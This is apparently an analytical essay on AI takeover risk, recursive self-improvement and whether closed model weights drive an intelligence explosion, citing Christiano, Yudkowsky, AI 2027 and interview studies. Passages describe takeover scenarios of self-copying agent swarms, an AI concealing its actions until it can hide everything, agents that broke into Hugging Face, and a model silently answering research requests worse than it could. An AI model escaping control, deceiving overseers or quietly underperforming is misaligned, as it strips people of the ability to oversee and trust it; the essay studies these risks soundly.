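They count less against a takeover that uses what already exists. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from Christiano in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Most of this happens on computers. The copies would still need electricity, chips and repairs, and for some time people would have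 to supply them, so the AIs would have a reason to keep people alive and working even though people would no longer be in charge.

Physical delays can also hurt defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. In computer security, where attack and defence are both software, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

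The winner might also be a person or a state. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Someone with secret access to the best models could use them to manipulate important officials. In the longer run, once a government has automated its main functions, someone could seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Good alignment doesn't prevent these outcomes and may make them worse, because an AI that does exactly what the person directing it intends won't refuse an order to help with a coup. All of these cases require oversight by everyone else to fail.

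### Whether people could correct the mistake

Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. Ord thinks self-improvement could prevent this by making the jump from one released model to the next much larger. Society would never experience the moderately harmful systems in between, so it could not learn from them before the very dangerous ones arrived. It would also have less time to adapt. At ten times the present pace, a law that takes two years to pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress.

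In 2018 Christiano argued that progress would be more gradual. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he reasoned, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. This applies to self-improvement too, since the worse AI would also improve itself, only more slowly. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled in any single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

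Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that smooth progress in a technology doesn't guarantee smooth effects. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, but it was of little practical use at that point. In his other example, which is more troubling for oversight, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does waits to act until it can hide everything. Its developers see nothing until then, even though its ability to conceal may have risen gradually.

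The agents that broke into Hugging Face are some evidence for Christiano's view. They acted even though they couldn't hide everything, and people caught them. Imperfect deceivers will presumably keep getting caught for a while, which will give people warning. Hanson went further and suggested that the transition to an AI economy would last roughly a decade, long enough for people to find alignment problems through standard testing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions his method of extrapolating from the lengths of earlier transitions in economic history. There have been very few such transitions, and none involved a technology that might behave differently during a test.

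Christiano is now much more worried. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In his November interview with Patel, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if they did not slow down.

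Christiano's change of mind is mostly about timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same situation in 2016. But the dates matter for his earlier forecast, because if superintelligence arrived within a year and doubled the economy the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. Weaker systems have appeared in sequence and proved useful, as he said, but they haven't transformed the economy, and they may not leave the years of adjustment that his argument seemed to imply.

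Christiano doubts that people would manage to stop partway. He thinks companies' methods of assessing risk are probably too immature to show when things are starting to go wrong. Even if a company noticed and paused, somebody might steal its models or methods and continue. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year. He admits that few people share this view.

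The premise that nobody can correct the mistake is false of today's systems. OpenAI's agents did real harm and remained under human control afterwards. The premise becomes true only if a system gets strong enough to resist correction before people realise they need to correct it, so it depends heavily on the two premises before it. If a person takes over instead, correction is easier to imagine, since dictators fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying them. But a dictator with enough capable AI might need few soldiers or officials.

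### Doom without self-improvement

An AI takeover may not require an intelligence explosion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat all of humanity even if it were no smarter than individual people. He estimated that a company that had trained a human-level AI could use the same hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies. If these copies shared a goal, they could earn or steal money, acquire more computers and recruit human helpers. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) also starts from misalignment, though Christiano warned his audience that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end".

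The estimate from Chan and colleagues that OpenAI could run about 20 million expert-level researchers supports the same point. That workforce would exist as soon as a human-level AI researcher did, before any self-improvement. Catastrophe may not even require a conflict. Companies and governments could hand one decision after another to AI systems because it was cheaper, until nobody understood the economy well enough to take the decisions back.

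But humanity's position would be much stronger if progress stayed at its ordinary pace. The copies would start out in a few known data centres and would have to stay unnoticed until they had secured hardware elsewhere. Several other companies and governments would have similarly capable systems that could look for them. People would also have had years of experience with slightly weaker models.

Self-improvement takes away much of this. Faster progress leaves less time to check each system and pass laws. Larger jumps between models mean that the first system able to take over could come as a surprise, because nobody has seen intermediate versions misbehave. And if one developer's lead grows quickly enough, nobody else may have a comparable AI. Catastrophe could happen without self-improvement, but self-improvement makes it considerably harder to avoid. However, an explosion confined to mathematics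 and software, with broader abilities lagging far behind, could have the opposite effect by giving people powerful tools for defence before any system was capable of taking over.

### Worst case and expected case

The argument needs all five premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 50% each, it falls to 3%. This calculation is a useful check when every premise sounds plausible, but it gives only the probability of disaster by this route, and other routes don't depend on the first two premises.

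Bensinger and colleagues expect the worst case to happen. They stress that AI progress doesn't stop at the human level, citing the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten even the worst professionals to never losing to the best. They also expect a superintelligence to pursue goals and to have the wrong ones. Go is good evidence that machines can pass through the human range quickly, but weak evidence about what their goals will be, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

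In most other estimates, catastrophe is a serious possibility, but the estimates don't all refer to the same event. Hinton has called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. Christiano's figures are for a takeover. In the first of his Hinton Lectures, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined this as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also covers a takeover that everyone survives. He called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

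If a takeover in the next year would require superintelligence, then a 10% chance of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply about a 30% chance of takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives. This is rough, because the 10% allows for some slowing down and the one in three does not. But it suggests that even one of the most worried people close to the industry doesn't consider takeover the most likely immediate result of an intelligence explosion. A 10% risk of losing control of the world still justifies expensive precautions. People should judge these like insurance, by what they cost in the nine cases out of ten where no takeover happens as well as by what they prevent in the tenth.

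### What 25 researchers thought

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that many AI researchers take the same attitude. They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

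In 18 interviews, people worried that recursive self-improvement would amplify every other risk. One said that it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. So most were thinking of premise 3, and far fewer of a single winner.

Sixteen also doubted that growth would be explosive, because of technical constraints such as a shortage of compute. So at least 11 people had these doubts and still ranked the risk among the most urgent, which is consistent if they were thinking about the worst case. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

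The sharpest split was between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, and reported that their leaders encouraged them to discuss it. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas, and one said that people who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. To explain the split, company researchers pointed to past predictions of failure that had turned out wrong, while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are probably true, but we can't tell from them which group is right.

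The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them by searching for work on self-improvement, so those who agreed to talk probably took the subject more seriously than most. The interviews also predate nearly all of the acceleration at Anthropic, and some sceptics may have changed their minds since.

Twenty of the researchers also gave a clear answer about whether they expected companies to release models that could do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. According to the study's summary, 17 of 25 had the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

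Those who expected secrecy mostly thought a company wouldn't want to help its competitors, or would have better uses for scarce chips. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might buy research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected a release replied that companies have to keep raising money, which is difficult without products to sell. A PhD student thought companies could do both, keeping their largest model to themselves and selling cheaper ones trained on its outputs.

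## What a closed frontier is and whether the loop needs one

Keeping a model for internal use, as ten of those researchers expected, is one way to close it. A company can also sell access to a model while keeping its weights private, publish the weights while hiding how it made them, or let customers use the model for everything except AI research. People often confuse these restrictions, but they withhold different things from outsiders, and most of them still let the company use the model to develop its successor.

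### Four things a company can close

Closing a model's weights changes nothing inside the company, but outsiders can then use the model only through the company's website or its API, which lets their own programs send the model text and get answers back. They can't run the model on their own machines, retrain it as they like, or keep it if the company withdraws it. The company can also watch what they do and cut them off. But they can still use the model for AI research. A small laboratory that uses Claude through the API to write its training code gets much the same help as it would from a copy of the weights, as long as it can pay and the terms allow it.

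A company can also keep its research findings secret, including its training methods, its data recipe and the ideas that didn't work. Even companies that publish weights usually do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with its data recipe. Full openness is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Without the findings, outsiders can use a model but must work out for themselves how to make a better one. That is expensive, because most research compute goes on work other than the final training run. Findings also stay useful longer than weights. A model may be out of date within a year, while a better way of filtering data can help with every later model. The company's own researchers keep all of this knowledge, unless the company withholds it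 from some of them to prevent leaks, in which case they may repeat each other's failed experiments.

If a company deploys a model only internally, outsiders can't rent it, test it for dangers or train their own models on its answers. The company gives up revenue, but the model can continue doing research, possibly with more chips. Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute to serve customers. Moving that share to research would increase its research compute by perhaps half, though the company would soon struggle to pay for it. Holding back only the newest model and selling older ones frees fewer chips but keeps revenue coming in.

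A company can also sell a model but forbid particular uses, such as hacking or work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic, for example, has set limits on using Claude for AI research. The company can write a ban into its terms, train the model to refuse, or run a classifier, a separate program that blocks suspicious requests and answers. These restrictions work only while the weights are closed. As Dickson (2026) points out in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, people who run a model on their own hardware can switch off the classifier and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The bans are usually aimed at customers, so the company's own researchers can still use the model for the forbidden work.

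### How closed the frontier is in December 2026

The best models on sale have closed weights, but open-weight models are not far behind. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

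*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure. It counts the days since a closed model on public sale first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

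Other measures give longer lags. For hacking and other computer security tasks, Barry finds a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven months, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see, perhaps because some developers of open models tune them to the public tests. Most research problems have no published answers, so the longer figures are probably the better guide to how useful open models are for self-improvement, and half a year seems a fair estimate.

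Mozilla estimates from METR's data that a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. If the best closed model can do tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, the best open one can do tasks that take about seven.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that anyone can buy. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and developers of open models take another four months to match it, the best open model is seven months behind the one the company uses for its research.

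Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how strong the unreleased models are. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. According to the article, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Others hoped a company could keep its best model private and sell products based on it, for instance in science and mathematics.

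The report rests on more than two dozen anonymous sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that people had failed to solve for more than 150 years.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic is clearly right on the first point, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Internal deployment stops criminals from renting the model, but the model still runs, close to the company's own code and computers. It can also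 still do AI research, so an internal-only policy doesn't slow recursive self-improvement and might speed it up by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers.

### Four imagined worlds

Self-improvement requires a model good enough to do research, compute to run it and test its ideas, and a research pipeline (the code, data, tests and decisions that turn an idea into a finished model). We can test whether it also requires secrecy by imagining worlds with different kinds of access and asking whether the rounds of improvement would continue in each.

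Even with open weights, the loop could run mostly in one place if one company had most of the compute. Suppose that a company owns most of the world's AI chips and publishes the weights of every model on the day it finishes training. If Chan and colleagues' estimate is right, a company like OpenAI could set about 20 million expert-level AI researchers to work the same day. A university with a thousandth of the chips could run 20,000 of them, but it would also have only a thousandth of the compute for testing their ideas. Even a rival with a tenth of the company's chips would fall behind. In the standard model with a λ of 0.75, ten times the research input makes progress 5.6 times as fast, so the company would pull ahead even though everyone started with the same model.

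Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the "AI 2027" scenario, explains in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Alexander, 2026) that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab". Building models turned out to take enormous amounts of compute and training, so people who download a model "can use it but not improve upon it". That is slightly overstated, because anyone can retrain an open model to hack all day, as Alexander also says, and such narrow retraining can be cheap. But almost no one who can download a model can make it generally more capable.

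**One secretive company.** Suppose the company keeps its chips but publishes and sells nothing, so that outsiders know only that it exists. It would need a rich backer. This is close to what many people picture when they worry about an intelligence explosion, and the loop runs here too. But it also ran when the same company published all its weights, so it doesn't depend on secrecy. Taking away nine tenths of the company's chips would make far more difference, because it would then have only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments.

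**Everything open, compute dispersed.** Suppose hundreds of universities, companies and governments each own a small share of the chips and publish their weights, findings and code. The field as a whole then improves its own models, though no single organisation does so from start to finish. One group uses the best public model to find a better training method, and another uses that method to train the next public model.

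Progress in this world might well be slower. Many groups would unknowingly test the same ideas, and if useful experiments have to be close to full size, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, perhaps no group would have enough compute to run them. The groups could overcome that shortage by pooling their chips, and secrecy wouldn't help.

They might also get further than expected with modest compute. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, while OpenAI used perhaps eleven times as many for GPT-5. Kimi came within two points of GPT-5 on the capabilities index less than six months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and following other developers is easier than going first, so this is only weak evidence that small groups could advance the frontier themselves.

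**A model nobody may use for AI research.** Finally, suppose a company builds a very capable model and sells it to doctors, lawyers and engineers, but nobody, including the company's own staff, may use it for AI research. If everyone obeys, this model contributes nothing to its successor, however many chips the company owns.

Even this ban does not stop the whole loop, because people and other models can still build the successor. A company that uses a model four months older for its research has slightly worse researchers but can otherwise carry on. The ban would also have to cover much more than writing training code, including tasks as small as grading the next model's answers and fixing bugs in the software that schedules experiments. Companies would be tempted to call some of this work ordinary engineering.

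Still, the ban on research use is the only restriction in these four worlds that blocks a model's part in the loop. The loop needs a capable model, compute and a research pipeline, but it doesn't need secrecy or closed weights. Keeping a model out of the loop may require closed weights, though, because anyone with enough chips can ignore the ban if the weights are public.

CFG, a European think tank, also separates the two issues in its scenarios for advanced AI. One variable is whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress, and the other is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. Fast progress with several competitors is therefore one of the possible combinations. Including a combination doesn't prove that it could happen, but the scenarios contain no reason to think this one couldn't.

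### Why closure still matters in practice

Even if the loop could run without closure, companies might not have built it that way. The chips cost billions of dollars, and companies like Anthropic and OpenAI pay for them partly by selling access to models that nobody else has. If they published the weights on the first day, a cloud company could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it, because the cloud company would have no research costs to recover. Investors would probably put up less money, leaving the developers with fewer chips for the next round. Closure may therefore help companies get the compute that the loop needs.

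This is a serious point about today's companies, but it concerns how they earn money more than it concerns self-improvement. Amazon, which published Ergo's weights, has a large business outside AI models. A government could pay for chips out of taxes. A company also might not have to keep a model closed for long. If competitors take three to six months to publish something as good, the companies that lead in 2026 already have only a short period of exclusivity, and they have still raised enormous sums. It is hard to say how much shorter that period could get before the money ran out.

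Closure also affects who can take part. A cloud company with plenty of chips can download Kimi, a fairly capable model, and run it as a workforce of AI researchers. But it lacks the pipeline, including the data recipes and the knowledge of what has already failed. It would have to work these out itself, perhaps with the downloaded model's help. A company that keeps its findings secret can therefore keep a rival out of the race for a while, even if it gives the rival its weights. Leaked findings may help a rival more than leaked weights, at least if the rival already has a decent model.

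The leader also gains if it withholds a model that is especially good at research. Suppose research goes twice as fast with a new model, and one and a half times as fast with the previous one, as it would with neither. If the leader keeps the new model to itself for six months, it makes as much progress as it would in a year without either model, while an otherwise equally equipped rival with only the previous model makes nine months' worth. If the leader publishes the weights at once, both make a year's worth. The loop runs either way, but withholding the model puts the leader three months further ahead.

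### The secret company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story about an intelligence explosion, has a closed frontier throughout. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads its rivals by three to nine months. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 is making the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Several public models, including one with open weights, have caught up with Agent-1's predecessor, so OpenBrain releases Agent-1.

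After that, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It decides not to release the model, citing its dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on internal research. Only a small circle of staff and officials, and some Chinese spies, know what Agent-2 can do. The British government's testers have an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so the testers don't see the models it keeps internal. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4 and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. The public first hears about Agent-4 from a whistleblower in October.

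Secrecy is everywhere in AI 2027, but it doesn't drive the explosion. AI 2027 estimates that stealing Agent-1's weights would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, about the same gain as OpenBrain gets. The benefit comes from having the model, even if others have it too. China does steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By August its leading company, DeepCent, has adapted the stolen model but is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, and OpenBrain has 20%. For DeepCent, Agent-2 is in effect an open-weight model, and the outcome is much like the imagined world in which a company publishes everything and keeps its lead because it has more chips.

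Secrecy does more to hold back OpenBrain's American rivals. They have 50% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20%. Yet in July 2027 they are only releasing models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. If OpenBrain had published Agent-2 and its findings at once, these companies could have tripled their own pace half a year earlier. The explosion would still have happened, and quite possibly been bigger, but it would have taken place in several companies at the same time. So the assumption that the decisive work takes place inside one company depends on closure, even though the explosion doesn't.

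Andrew Dickson objected to the scenario soon after it came out, in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (Dickson, 2025). Dickson said that it leaves out open models. It does include one from early 2026, but open models play no part after that. At the time, open models were about a year behind closed ones. Dickson argued that if this gap persisted, a model that frightened its own developers in 2027 would be available to everyone in 2028, often without safeguards, so the scenario could not reasonably treat it as a threat to the species in one year and ignore it the next.

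Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the comments that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is "so long that it means irrelevance". He argued that a minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of Agent-2 in 2028, but by then an army of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military, and could find and stop anyone who used the open model to build a weapon. He added that he and his co-authors had thought about this only a little and had very limited space, and that he was "not confident" about any of it.

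In the 2026 follow-up, Dickson remains unpersuaded and points out that the reply seems to assume something close to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, set up within about two years. The scenario does not describe this, and no country could easily impose it on the others, even with the technology to do so. Dickson also thinks closed models are not far enough ahead.

Dickson and Kokotajlo are partly arguing about different dangers. Dickson is mostly worried about what people might do with open models, such as making a virus, and a model doesn't have to be near the frontier to help with that. The objection is strong here, because a weapon that was possible in 2027 remains possible in 2028, and the reply depends on defences that nobody has built. Kokotajlo's answer works better on whether open models could compete in the loop, because acceleration turns a short lag into a large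 gap in progress. At OpenBrain's pace, fifty times the old one, an open model four months behind would be missing almost seventeen years of progress at the old rate.

But open models are irrelevant only if the explosion is already fast. Kokotajlo conceded that the answer depends on the speed of takeoff. At twice the old pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, a four-month lag equals eight months of progress at the old pace. A model that far behind would still be a useful researcher. Open models therefore become irrelevant as a result of a fast explosion inside a closed company, so their irrelevance can't also be a reason to expect one. Until the leader has accelerated a great deal, others still have a chance to start the loop with models they can download.

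Few actors could take that chance. OpenBrain's real counterparts have their own models and don't need Kimi, and most people who download it have far too few chips. An open model would make the most difference to an actor with a lot of compute but no frontier model, such as a large cloud company or a government that has bought chips. *AI 2027* includes one such actor, which has to steal its model.

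## Whether restricting access slows the loop

If a company refuses to sell its best model to a cloud company with plenty of chips, the cloud company's research slows. AI progress as a whole may not slow, because the leading company sets the pace of the frontier. A restriction can hold back every follower while the leader's loop runs as fast as before, or even faster.

Closure affects speed in at least six ways:

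| What closure does | Followers' pace | Leader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals lose a research tool | Slower | No direct effect |
| Rivals find it harder to copy the model from its answers | Slower | No direct effect |
| Developers rediscover findings instead of sharing them | Slower | Slightly slower |
| The developer gives up revenue that buys compute | Perhaps faster, if customers go to them | Slower, after a delay |
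| Chips that served customers become free for research | No direct effect | Faster at once |
| Rivals change how hard they race | Unclear | Unclear |

### Losing the tool

A rival that can't get the best model will use the next best, so it loses only the difference between the two. If the newest model doubles the pace of research and the previous one raises it by half, as in the earlier example, a rival limited to the previous model loses a quarter of its pace. OpenAI and Google lose less than that when Anthropic withholds a model, because they have strong models of their own. A university that rents all its models loses the most, though if the present lag holds, somebody will probably publish weights of similar quality within about half a year.

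Closure also makes distillation harder. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy the stronger model's abilities. This spares the developer much of the trial and error that went into the original. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning, partly because the reasoning would make such good training data.

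Blocking distillation also mostly affects followers, since a copy is rarely better than the original. But a follower that saves a year's research budget by copying can spend the money on improving the model further. Blocking distillation could therefore slow progress at the frontier if the follower was close to taking the lead.

### Sharing findings

AI companies used to publish much more of their research. *AI Waves 13*, a newsletter, points to the 2023 GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model, citing competition and safety. The research companies still publish tends to describe products they have already shipped, so several of them are probably paying for the same failed experiments.

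A simple calculation shows roughly how much this slows progress. Suppose that research output is proportional to the square root of research labour (λ = 0.5 in the growth model). If four equal developers work in secret and each repeats what the others do, the frontier moves at the pace of one developer. If they pool their work, they have four times the labour and produce √4 = 2 times the output, so the frontier moves twice as fast.

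If one developer has 70% of the labour, it alone produces √0.7, or about 0.84, of what everyone could produce together. Pooling therefore makes the frontier only about 20% faster. A small developer with 10% of the labour gains far more, because the pool moves more than three times as fast as that developer would alone. When one company dominates, secrecy about findings therefore slows the followers much more than it slows the frontier.

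These numbers are illustrative. Better ones would require data on how much research labour each developer has, how many experiments developers duplicate, and how steeply output rises with labour. The result is quite sensitive to the last of these. With an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, pooling makes the four equal developers 2.8 times as fast as one, and the dominant leader 31% faster.

Counting staff is no longer enough to measure research labour, because AI systems do so much of the work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary. A company's share of the world's research labour could therefore change a lot within a few months.

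As AI does more of the research, that share will depend mostly on chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the compute and its American rivals have 50%. If labour were divided the same way, pooling the American companies' work would make the frontier advance about 1.9 times as fast as OpenBrain would alone. This is closer to the case of four equals than to that of a dominant leader.

The exponent may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel, which better technology might raise. If agents get good at dividing up work, pooling them will help more than it does today. Otherwise, a leader that already has more agents than it can coordinate would gain little from adding everyone else's.

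The calculation also assumes perfect secrecy, but researchers change jobs, and rivals learn where to look just from hearing that a method works. Some of the pooling already happens this way, so the remaining gain from full openness is probably smaller than calculated.

### Revenue and chips

A developer that keeps its best model to itself immediately gets a one-time increase in chips for research, but loses income later. In Tadepalli's model, increasing Anthropic's research compute by 50% makes progress about 20% faster if research labour stays the same. Progress would be faster still if some of the extra chips ran additional AI researchers.

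The lost income matters more with time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will build up compute in steps, paying for a larger system, waiting to see what products based on it earn, and then deciding whether to pay for the next. A company with nothing to sell can't show investors any earnings before they make that decision.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some idea of how slower investment would affect AI progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. The model assumes that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a purely software-driven explosion. Its estimate of how much lost revenue would slow progress is therefore about as large as could be reasonable.

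Some invented growth rates show how the two effects compare. Suppose a company's compute would normally double every year, but withholding its models slows this to a doubling every two years, or 41% growth a year. Suppose also that withholding them gives the company one and a half times as much research compute at the start. This advantage disappears after about 14 months, and from then on the company has less research compute than if it had kept selling access.

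So a company that expects to fully automate its research within a year has a reason to stop serving customers, while one that expects to need five years does not. This may be why companies in fiction about an intelligence explosion so often become more secretive as it approaches. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, some executives complain in 2027 about wasting compute on customers.

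Some people who want to slow the loop have proposed devoting more compute to serving users, rather than restricting access. Compute that is serving users isn't available for testing new training methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference. If automated research becomes too dangerous, IFP, a think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move compute and talent into running models and finding new applications for them.

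### Whether rivals race harder

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices. But he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals see what the leader has achieved and try to match it.

If the leader hides its best model, rivals have less to react to and may relax, or they may assume the worst and spend more. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* adds that if progress inside companies accelerates but they keep releasing models at the usual intervals, insiders will see steady improvement while outsiders see larger and larger jumps. A rival might then do little for months and panic after a release. Nobody seems to have good evidence on which reaction is more common.

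A leader can also use secret findings to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a competition between a leader and a laggard in which new technology benefits its owner but spreads the risks widely. The laggard may agree not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal must be self-enforcing, meaning that both sides must keep finding it worthwhile. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

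This is a theoretical model, so it can't show that AI companies or governments would make such a deal. But it does show why secrecy doesn't always make races worse and openness doesn't always make them better. The leader gives the laggard a reason to hold back by offering to share work it hasn't published, which it can't do if it has already published everything or won't share anything.

### The leader's dilemma

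Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, doubts the common assumption that recursive self-improvement would make the leader's advantage permanent. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to train GPT-8, and then sells GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

This overstates how easily a follower could take over, because the follower would also need chips and a research pipeline. The leader does face a dilemma, though, because selling its best model helps rivals catch up but also brings in income it needs for the next one.

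A study by the research organisation RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider deployment and reinvestment strengthen one another until followers can no longer catch up. A company that stops deploying its best models drops out of this commercial loop to speed up the research loop. If it misjudges the timing, a rival that kept selling may end up with more chips.

A company could compromise by selling weaker general models, strong models for narrow purposes, or finished products such as drug designs. It could also ration outsiders' use of its best model. How much income these options would bring in depends on the competition. According to one reply to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, there will be a lot of competition, because cheap models will be able to do much of what expensive ones do. Then a slightly better model wouldn't sell for a much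 higher price, so the leader would lose less by keeping it to itself, though sole use of it would also be worth less.

A more ambitious compromise is for a company to sell its best model for everything except AI research. The company keeps nearly all its customers and still denies rivals the model's help with that research. Anthropic tried this in June 2026.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

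On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class that the general public could use. It had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a few trusted partners, but came with extra safeguards. According to the launch announcement, these covered computer security, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier detected one of these topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see a notice.

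A fourth area appeared only in the 319-page system card. When a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable would still answer, but less well than it could, and the user would not be told. Such requests included building pre-training pipelines, writing software for training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company said it might alter the user's request before it reached the model, retrain a small part of the model, or use steering vectors, which shift the network's internal activity in a chosen direction. It estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

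Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the limit to a fear of "accelerating other AI developers" in building systems as risky as its own, possibly without comparable safeguards. The company was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain those who ignored the terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was mainly worried about rivals in China.

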